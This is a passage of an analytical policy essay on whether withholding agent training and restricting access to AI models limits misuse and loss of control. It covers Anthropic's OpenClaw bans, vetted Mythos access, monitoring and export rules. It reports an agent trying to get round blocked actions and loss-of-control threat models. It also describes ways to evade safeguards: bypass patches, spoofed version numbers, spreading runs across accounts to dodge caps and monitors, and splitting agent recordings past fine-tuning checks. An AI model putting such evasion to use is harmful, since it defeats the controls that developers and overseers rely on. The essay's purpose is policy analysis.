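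A proper test would put the same model, with and without long-task training, in the same scaffold, with equally long runs and the same blocked actions, and count how often each version tried to get round the block. If the version without long-task training tried as often in a persistent loop, the training would not be the main cause. OpenAI's repair also complicates the proposal, since it used more training to make the model remember its instructions. A developer who avoids training on long runs altogether would have to leave out that training too.

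### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person who wants to cause harm gives the agent its goal. Readable plans offer little protection if only the person who wrote the prompt reads them. Whether the model has hidden goals also makes no difference, so the risk depends mainly on how capable the agent is.

The objection is therefore strongest on misuse, though its strength depends on the task. Withholding agent training would barely hinder the search for flaws in code, but could delay long attacks on a network. The delay would be shorter for an open-weight model, because outsiders can retrain it.

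In a loss of control, the system pursues something that nobody intended. For this risk, the objection is weak against a developer who keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders add only scaffolds. If the model has no hidden goals, an outsider's loop won't give it any, so the proposal achieves its main aim. The wrapped model can still overreach while pursuing the goal it was given, and no experiment has compared how often wrapped and trained agents do this.

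Open weights make the objection much stronger, because outsiders can use reinforcement learning on long tasks and so restore the cause of the danger. Distillation may do so indirectly. MacDermott mentioned that a seemingly safe method could still create an agent if it involved training on the outputs of a highly agentic system. Nobody has shown whether a student model also picks up its teacher model's unwanted habits.

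Some people might also cause a loss of control deliberately, and a capable predictor and a loop would be enough for them to do it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself, and that this would be just as dangerous as an accident.

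## OpenClaw and Anthropic's rules on outside scaffolds

In early 2026 OpenClaw, another outsider's scaffold, drew even more attention than AutoGPT had. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as a side project to see what would happen if a language model had a lasting memory, tools and a way to message people on WhatsApp or Telegram, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). He renamed it twice in late January, first because Anthropic thought its original name, "Clawdbot", sounded too much like "Claude". By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, more than AutoGPT had after three and a half years.

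### How OpenClaw keeps running

OpenClaw runs on a computer the user leaves on, such as an old desktop or a rented server. The user writes to OpenClaw in a messaging app, which passes the message to a model in a tool loop that can browse the web, manage a calendar and run code.

Unlike AutoGPT, which worked only when someone gave it a goal, OpenClaw also works when nobody has asked for anything, because a timer calls the model every 30 minutes. *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a page of OpenClaw's documentation, reproduces the instruction sent with each call, which is to read a file of notes, consider outstanding tasks, and sometimes check on the user during the day. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed phrase instead of a message. The agent's apparent initiative comes from this timer, which any programmer could add.

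The ability to do something useful on each call comes mostly from the model. The example settings in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025) use Claude Opus 4.5, which solved about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified in a 100-line loop. AutoGPT's users had only GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained mainly as a chat assistant. OpenClaw's users could choose models already trained as agents, so its popularity is not evidence that a scaffold can replace that training. It does suggest that many people want their own agent and will set one up if the model is good enough.

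OpenClaw accepts models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the user can switch with one command.

Nobody knows how many copies of OpenClaw were running. At the start of April, The Next Web gave an estimate of more than 135,000. The same figure had appeared two months earlier as a count of copies that security researchers could reach over the internet. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, attributes it to the security company SecurityScorecard. If the April estimate comes from that count, it was out of date and left out the copies researchers couldn't reach, so the true number was probably higher.

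The count also shows how carelessly people ran OpenClaw. It accepted connections from any network unless the user restricted it, and thousands of copies lacked available security fixes. An attacker who took over a copy could reach whatever its owner had connected to it, such as saved passwords and private messages.

### The January block

Anthropic's subscribers pay a fixed price, from $20 to $200 a month, to use Claude up to a limit in Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code. Developers who use the API pay for every token. A subscriber signs in with an account, while a developer's program sends an API key, a secret code Anthropic uses to bill the developer. Many people who ran OpenClaw or OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, connected it to their subscription because this was much cheaper than the API.

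On 9 January 2026 these connections stopped working without announcement. The tools had been sending Anthropic's servers the same identifying details as Claude Code, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, and Anthropic had begun to reject them. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, later said Anthropic had blocked the tools because they produced unusual traffic and did not send the usage data that Claude Code reports, which made it harder to find faults, set limits and help customers. He also said Anthropic had lifted all the account bans it knew the problem had triggered.

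PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) describes one developer who posted a patch to bypass the block within hours and expected it to work "for a while". OpenCode soon released a version that ran on ChatGPT subscriptions, with OpenAI's help. Other customers cancelled their Claude plans or said they would. One asked why Anthropic cared which program people used, since the usage limits were the same in all of them.

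### The February terms and the April ban

Anthropic put the rule in writing between 17 and 20 February. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that the new consumer terms allowed subscribers' login tokens only in Claude Code and on Claude.ai, and required API keys for everything else. According to Engineer's Codex, developers protested and Anthropic then said that nothing was changing. That was partly true, because Anthropic had been enforcing a version of the rule on its servers since January. Google had similarly restricted the accounts of Gemini subscribers who had connected them to OpenClaw a few days earlier.

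Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the wider ban on X the evening before it took effect on 4 April. Subscribers could no longer use their plan limits in OpenClaw, and Anthropic said it would extend the ban to all outside scaffolds in the following weeks. Subscribers could still run Claude in these scaffolds by buying "extra usage", billed by the token, or by using an API key. Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* describes a one-time credit, worth about a month's subscription, to ease the change.

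Cherny's reason was capacity. He said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) attributes the strain to agents that can run all day and use far more tokens than someone typing into a chat window.

Outside scaffolds also cost Anthropic more for the same work, because of caching. Anthropic's servers can store the processed form of the history that a scaffold resends at every step, and reuse it if the next call begins in exactly the same way. Cherny said outside tools often bypassed this. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the documentation page on connecting to Claude, lists prices for the later Claude Opus 5.5 that show how much it matters:

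- New input costs $4 per million tokens, and cached input costs $0.20.
- Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and sends a history of 100,000 tokens each time, or 10 million tokens in total.
- Without the cache, the input costs $40.
- With the cache, it costs about $2.50, including the charge for storing the text the first time.

OpenClaw's timer makes caching harder. The listed storage price is for a cache that lasts five minutes, so the cache would expire before an agent that wakes every half hour ran again.

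Estimates of the total subsidy vary widely. The Next Web put the API cost of one busy OpenClaw copy at $1,000 to $5,000 a day, which over a month would be at least 150 times the price of the $200 plan. It also reported that users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before, and that analysts had estimated a more than fivefold price gap. The daily figure must describe extreme cases, but even the lowest estimate would mean Anthropic was charging heavy users less than a fifth of its API price.

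Steinberger did not accept the explanation. He had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, in February, leaving OpenClaw to a foundation that OpenAI supports. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own scaffold and then locking out open source. He and an investor, Dave Morin, had tried to talk Anthropic out of the ban and, by their account, delayed it by a week.

### The credit scheme and its suspension

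The ban began to loosen within three weeks. KOCPC reported that on 21 April OpenClaw's documentation included a note saying Anthropic staff had told the project it could again use Claude through Claude Code's command line. Users in a Hacker News (2026) discussion that day disagreed about what the rule was. One said Anthropic had been blocking this route by looking for keywords from OpenClaw's instructions, and seemed to have stopped. Another was still getting notices that outside apps would be billed as extra usage.

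Anthropic announced a formal replacement on 13 May. From 15 June, each subscriber would get a separate monthly credit for automated use, including use in outside scaffolds. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) gives the amounts as $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Anthropic would charge this use against the credit at API prices, and any unused credit would expire at the end of the month.

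If OpenClaw sends 50,000 tokens each time its timer goes off, 48 times a day, it uses 2.4 million input tokens a day. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost $3 per million input tokens, that comes to $7.20 a day before the model has done any work, so a $20 credit would run out in less than three days.

Theo Browne, who makes programming videos and first reported the January block, told subscribers that the scheme would cut their usage in outside tools by a factor of 25. Another developer, Kun Chen, said the change made him more optimistic about OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the change as a chance for OpenAI to win heavy users over to Codex.

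Anthropic suspended the scheme on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's notice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that automated use of Claude Code and use in third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". An update on 7 October gave some plans monthly API credits, which subscribers can spend by using an API key, but left the subscription rules unchanged. Subscribers had therefore been free to use at least some outside apps since June, and the October credits only added a second way to pay.

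Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still requires the people who build those apps to use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login in their own products or send requests through their users' subscriptions, and Anthropic can enforce this without notice. But subscribers may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, and OpenClaw can work by starting that copy on the user's own computer.

This distinction may explain why some users were still paying extra in July. The pseudonymous developer Invidious Musings, in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), describes connecting a Claude subscription to the coding scaffold Pi and getting a warning that Anthropic would bill Pi's use by the token. Pi signed in to the Claude account directly instead of running Claude Code. The developer switched to Qwen and GLM models, which worked well enough to replace Claude Sonnet.

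### What Anthropic could and could not block

In January, Anthropic cut off an outside scaffold on its own servers in less than a day, without warning anyone or changing the model. This matters for the objection because outsiders who build on a closed model need the developer's permission every time the loop runs.

Anthropic could cut off a scaffold more reliably than it could recognise one. By users' accounts, it relied on identifying details, keywords and, in one case, the name of a file in the user's folder. Such signs are easy to change and can flag the wrong people. Invidious Musings describes Anthropic charging subscribers for outside tools they were not using. Nor does a version number prove that a request came from Claude Code. According to its documentation, OpenClaw sends a Claude Code version number with its requests when users sign in one particular way. If Anthropic's server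 rejects that version as too old, OpenClaw copies the required number from the rejection and tries again.

The ban changed who paid for agency much more than it limited agency. Anthropic never stopped outsiders from running Claude in OpenClaw through the API. It charged for every token there, so it had no reason to look for scaffolds. Subscribers also kept Claude Code, which puts the same models in a tool loop. Subscribers who did not want to pay more could switch to ChatGPT plans, open-weight models or models on their own machines, and the open-source tools made switching easy.

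Commercial pressure probably helped reverse the ban, but the evidence is circumstantial. Customers were leaving, OpenAI was courting them, and Anthropic suspended its replacement scheme on the day it was due to begin, giving no reason in its notice. Anthropic was also adding computing capacity, including access to a data centre with more than 220,000 graphics processors, which would have made the ban less necessary if capacity was the real problem.

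Under either explanation, the case is a poor guide to a ban made for safety. Anthropic's stated reasons were cost, capacity and technical support, not what the agents might do. A company that wanted to recover its costs could relax the rule once customers objected enough or once it had more computers. A company that thought the agents were dangerous would also have had to close the paid route, giving up revenue that Anthropic kept throughout the dispute. It would face the same rivals and angry customers, but Anthropic's retreat over prices does not show whether such a company would give in.

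## What restrictions on access would change

Anthropic set its subscription rules for financial reasons. On 7 April 2026, three days after its ban on outside scaffolds took effect, it restricted a model because of what the model could do. The later restriction is a better guide to whether a developer can keep a strong agent away from outsiders.

### Who can use Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, nearly all without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", so the company was restricting access to a model that was already a capable agent.

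Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners reached it through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and none received the weights. The public got no access, so people outside these organisations could not wrap the model in a tool loop.

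Anthropic widened access within two months. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. These work in industries including power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also got access.

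Also in June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against dangerous uses. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". US export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations once the government approved.

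The arrangement is still in place in December. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newest Mythos has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its work in areas such as hacking and biology. The two score almost the same on tests where the safeguards seldom intervene. On a set of command-line science tasks, for example, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the April price.

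Anthropic therefore no longer withholds agency from the public. It withholds certain subjects, and it decides who may work on them.

### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Security workers apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which since 6 October has had three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest.

OpenAI chose a wider release from the start. A week after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was adding tiers to its own programme and giving the most thoroughly verified users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI now calls this vetting Daybreak.

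| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and adults |
| Authorised attacks, to test a system | Red Team Access, organisations only, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, organisations only |
| Most restricted | Specialized Access, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a further approval |
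| Use on behalf of clients | needs separate approval | not under Daybreak; a partner programme covers it |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped approaches to access since April. Every Anthropic tier now includes Mythos 5.2, though the safeguards vary by tier, so an independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can apply to use it. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for organisations in Daybreak Red.

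Both companies let approved users build any scaffold they like for their own work, but neither lets them pass the model on freely. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt Mythos directly, so a vetted company can wrap the model but can't sell the wrapped version to unvetted customers.

Honest users lose time and work to these restrictions. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand was making Red Team applications take longer. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to be at least a year old and employ two testers with certificates in offensive security. The safeguards may block permitted work even for approved users. At Fable 5's launch, an Anthropic manager told Axios, for *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), that the company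 was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might get routed away from the model. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

The restriction gave defenders a head start of roughly four months, until GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could also attack Firefox on its own, came out in August. Mythos was probably still the better attacker, but anyone could now download GLM-5.3.

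### Removing tool calls

A developer who wanted to withhold agency, and not only certain subjects, might begin by removing function calling from the API. Outsiders built loops around o1-preview and R1 without it, since a scaffold can extract commands from ordinary text and request another reply when the format is wrong. If one reply in ten is unusable, the loop needs about 11% more calls (1 ÷ 0.9).

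The restriction would stop people who depend on ready-made products that expect function calling, but only until somebody adapted those products. METR adapted its scaffold for R1 in less than a week. The restriction would mostly burden companies with ordinary uses for tool calls, such as a shop whose assistant looks up orders.

A model that refused to write any commands would be harder to get around, but it would also turn away programmers, who routinely ask for them. A developer could instead run a few tools itself, such as a search engine, and refuse to connect any others. Honest users would keep much of the benefit of tools, since search alone brought R1-0528 almost level with V3.1 on short factual questions. However, an outsider could still parse the model's text and run other tools.

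### Limits on tokens and speed

Agents use a lot of tokens, so a cap on usage looks like a good way to find or stop them. Short runs are hard to spot this way because long chats use a lot too, as the server processes the whole conversation again for every reply. If each exchange adds *t* tokens and the chat has *n* exchanges, then:

**tokens processed = *t* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2**

Suppose each question and its answer total 800 tokens, or about 600 words. A long chat of 60 exchanges then comes to 1.46 million tokens, because the model processes the earlier exchanges again each time. The last column below is the total multiplied by the Mythos 5.2 input price, ignoring the higher price of output and the discount for cached text.

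| Activity | Tokens processed | Length of a chat with the same total | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chat | 1.46 million | 60 exchanges | $12 |
| Short agent run | 500,000 | 35 exchanges | $4 |
| Medium agent run | 2.5 million | 79 exchanges | $20 |
| Long agent run | 100 million | 500 exchanges | $800 |

The short run, which is as large as METR allowed its GPT-4 agents in 2024, uses about a third as many tokens as the chat. The medium run uses less than twice as many as the chat, so its volume would look like a heavy chat user's. Only the long run stands out by volume, because it uses as many tokens as 68 long chats, more than anyone could hold in a day.

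Even the long run is easy to hide. Since the scaffold sends the full history each time, it can send every call from a different account, and 40 accounts would process 2.5 million tokens each. Timing is more revealing than volume because a program may send its next call a second after the last reply, but it can also wait longer between calls to avoid detection.

A cap low enough to catch the medium run would also catch many honest users. Claude Opus 4.6 read a median of 755,000 tokens per command line job in one scaffold, so a programmer who delegates 20 such jobs a day would use about 15 million tokens.

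Rate limits are more useful against work that outsiders need to finish quickly. Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel made at least two calls for each of about 35,000 files, or at least 70,000 calls in total. At 1,000 calls a day, one account would need at least 70 days instead of ten hours. Seventy accounts could finish in about a day, so the limit's effect depends on whether the developer knows that the accounts have the same owner.

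### Identity checks and monitoring

Identity checks make extra accounts hard to get, because 40 accounts need 40 people or companies willing to register. Anthropic asks individual applicants to its security programme for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a registration number. Such checks stop casual abuse and most bulk registration, but they also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

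Checking customers does not stop someone with a clean record and bad intentions, or someone who uses another customer's access. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation, uncovered by Amazon, in which groups linked to China stole keys to AI models and used them to pay for the model calls that searched for more keys. A stolen key belongs to a customer who has already passed the check. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in its security programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop allowing long-lived keys for Defense Access.

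Developers can monitor what an account is doing throughout a run, because a scaffold has to send the model the result of every action. OpenAI did this with its own long-running model. The developer has to keep the data to do this. By default, Anthropic stores what users of Mythos models send and receive for 30 days. Companies with confidential data often object, and Anthropic is preparing a version that runs automated checks on records kept in the customer's own systems.

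Monitoring has caught serious misuse. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's threat reports, describes a state-sponsored group that connected Claude Code to outside tools and turned it into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic could document the case because the model ran under its control. The firm adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose other providers or open-source models to avoid monitoring.

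An authorised test and a crime can consist of the same steps, so telling them apart often requires knowing who owns the target. Vetting supplies some of that information. Without it, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose one run in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million runs, it would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so a developer that closed every flagged account would lose about 111 honest customers for each attacker.

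A ban on all agents would need a different monitor that detects loops. In a loop, each request repeats the previous text with some machine output added to the end. But a customer service assistant leaves the same pattern, and so does someone who pastes error messages into a chat. Anthropic's attempts to detect OpenClaw and similar programs drew complaints from subscribers who were not using them.

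### Closing fine-tuning services

Closing the fine-tuning service would stop outsiders from training a closed model to act as an agent. Scaffolds made only of code would still work, and outsiders could still retrain another developer's open-weight model. Honest customers would lose the ability to teach a model their own document formats or house style.

A developer might prefer to keep the service and reject only recordings of agents at work. That is difficult to enforce because a customer can split a 50-step run into 50 examples, each with the text so far and the next command. Many of these examples would look like ordinary programming questions.

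The developer has a better check because the fine-tuned model stays on its servers. It could test each customised model on long tasks and refuse to run any that did much better than the original. The test would need a good scaffold to detect the improvement, and testing thousands of customers' models would be expensive.

### Barring distillation

Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so a developer can lose control of a skill without publishing any weights. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic complained in October of industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning through API requests. Anthropic responded with a function called "preserved thinking", which prevents users from modifying the conversation history.

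This restriction also affects scaffolds that shorten the history during long runs. These scaffolds could probably start a new conversation with a summary instead, but they would lose the discount on cached text and any information the summary left out.

The measures work best against companies that copy on a huge scale. A small team needs much less data. *Meta-Task* got its large gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from only 3,221 recorded runs. At 500,000 tokens each, those runs would total 1.6 billion tokens. Spread over 40 accounts and 30 days, that is about 1.3 million tokens per account per day, slightly less than one long chat.

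Withholding agent training would help a developer here, because a model that performs poorly as an agent produces few runs worth copying. But an outsider could still copy its reasoning to build a stronger open-weight reasoning model, then train that model to act as an agent. *Kimi-Dev* suggests this order is efficient.

Companies can close accounts and sue, but they have little power over a competitor in another country. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to put the Chinese laboratories involved in distillation on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. Zhou found that the government had listed none of them for distillation by mid-October. A broad law could also hinder ordinary research, since universities and nonprofits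 use distillation too.

### Delaying or refusing the release of weights

Every restriction so far depends on the developer running the model, so none of them survives a release of the weights, which is permanent.

Withholding the weights is the strongest step a single developer can take. Delaying their release has some of the same value. The developer could offer the model through its API for a year and see what outsiders' scaffolds achieve with it before deciding whether to release the weights.

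Delaying the release of a model's weights protects people only until somebody else publishes a model of similar ability. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on security work, so if a leading company withheld its weights for twelve months, roughly the last five to eight months might make little difference. This estimate depends on rivals continuing to publish at their present pace.

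An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that open-weight models were already extremely useful for organising attacks. Its example was Kimi K2.5, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. In one evaluation, Kimi performed competitively on structured security tasks but was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. Anthropic was worried about those last two skills, so the example does not show that restricting access to Mythos was pointless. GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox is better evidence that such restrictions work only for a limited time.

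Refusing to release a model's weights would hurt honest users more than any other measure on this list. Researchers at the Allen Institute could not have done their work on a closed model, and Cursor built its product on Kimi's weights. Hospitals and law firms that keep their data on their own machines would lose the model, as would people in countries where the developer doesn't sell access.

### Resold access and cheap open models

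On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to the wide availability of hacking scaffolds "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A reseller buys or steals access to a closed model and resells it. The developer sees the reseller's accounts, which may have passed every check, and a mixture of traffic from many buyers. That weakens identity checks and makes it harder to tell which calls belong to the same run. The developer can still close the accounts, and buyers then have to find a new seller.

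The NCSC saw Artex more than any other scaffold. A Chinese security engineer published it on GitHub in the summer. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), Artex has no model of its own and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. The user states a goal in words, and agents turn it into commands. Some intrusions went from choosing the target to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

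A published scaffold is as hard to recall as published weights. The engineer withdrew the Artex scaffold on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people's copies and a commercial version kept it in circulation. By early November researchers could see more than 1,600 copies on the open internet.

Attackers could have connected Artex to the strongest closed models, but most chose DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI says they did so because these models were cheap, capable enough and had no visible safeguards when the user described the work as a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses). This suggests that price and safeguards on closed models push many attackers towards weaker ones, which has some value. But the weaker models were good enough because, according to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. Basic security would have prevented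 nearly everything it had seen, and the scaffolds were noisy enough to detect easily.

Artex provides little evidence about whether a scaffold can replace agent training, because DeepSeek's recent models, including V4-Flash, can already work at a command line. An attacker who uses one gets DeepSeek's agent training along with the model. Withholding agent training from another developer's model would not have affected these attacks.

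### The US rule on rented chips

Governments can also slow the developers who would otherwise supply the agents that others withhold. Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models, had rented American chips in data centres outside China. In November, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

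"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, counted across linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

That is far too few chips to train a leading model from scratch, but plenty to retrain one. Together AI used 64 H100s for DeepSWE. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used 512 H200s, which have the same score per chip as H100s and a combined score of about 8.1 million. Chinese teams could rent enough chips for either project without crossing the threshold, as long as the data centre's other Chinese customers did not use up the allowance. The rule may slow the next generation of base models, but outsiders could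 still add agency to existing ones.

Early reports suggest the rule will slow the large developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both the rule and the American companies' blocks on distillation. The rule is only a week old and can hardly have caused much delay by itself, so the GLM-5.5 delays are weak evidence of the size of its effect.

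Limits on chips and limits on distillation depend on each other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip curbs, because a developer can draw on its American rivals' abilities instead of building everything itself. A developer with fewer chips also has more reason to distill its rivals' models.

The rule formally removes a January 2025 export classification for certain AI model weights, which the government had stopped enforcing that May. It doesn't restrict the publication of weights. American policy in late 2026 thus limits who can train large models but doesn't restrict finished open-weight models.

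### Acting alone and acting together

If a developer leaves out agent training, keeps its weights private and closes its fine-tuning service, outsiders can't add that training to the model. They can still wrap the model in a tool loop, but the developer can vet users and block uses that its monitoring detects. These restrictions cover only the developer's own model, and customers who want a trained agent can buy one from a competitor, as some Claude subscribers did when Anthropic restricted OpenClaw.

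Some measures need several companies to cooperate. An attacker banned by one company can register with another unless the companies share information about banned accounts. Outsiders can also combine models from different companies through distillation. If one developer publishes a strong reasoner without agent training and another sells a trained agent, an outsider can record the agent at work and train the reasoner on the recordings. The effect of the first developer's restraint then depends on how well the second protects its outputs.

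Governments are needed to deal with people who have no reason to cooperate. Companies can cancel stolen API keys, but only the police can arrest the people who sell them. Export rules can slow a foreign developer that would never sign a voluntary agreement. A government could also forbid its own companies to publish the weights of dangerous models, but it would need other governments to do the same.

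Partial cooperation among developers helps much more with vetting users than with keeping weights private. If nine of ten leading developers vetted their users carefully, attackers would have fewer strong models to choose from, and the tenth would attract attention. But if one developer released its weights, everyone would have a model to retrain even if the other nine kept theirs private, and the release could not be undone.
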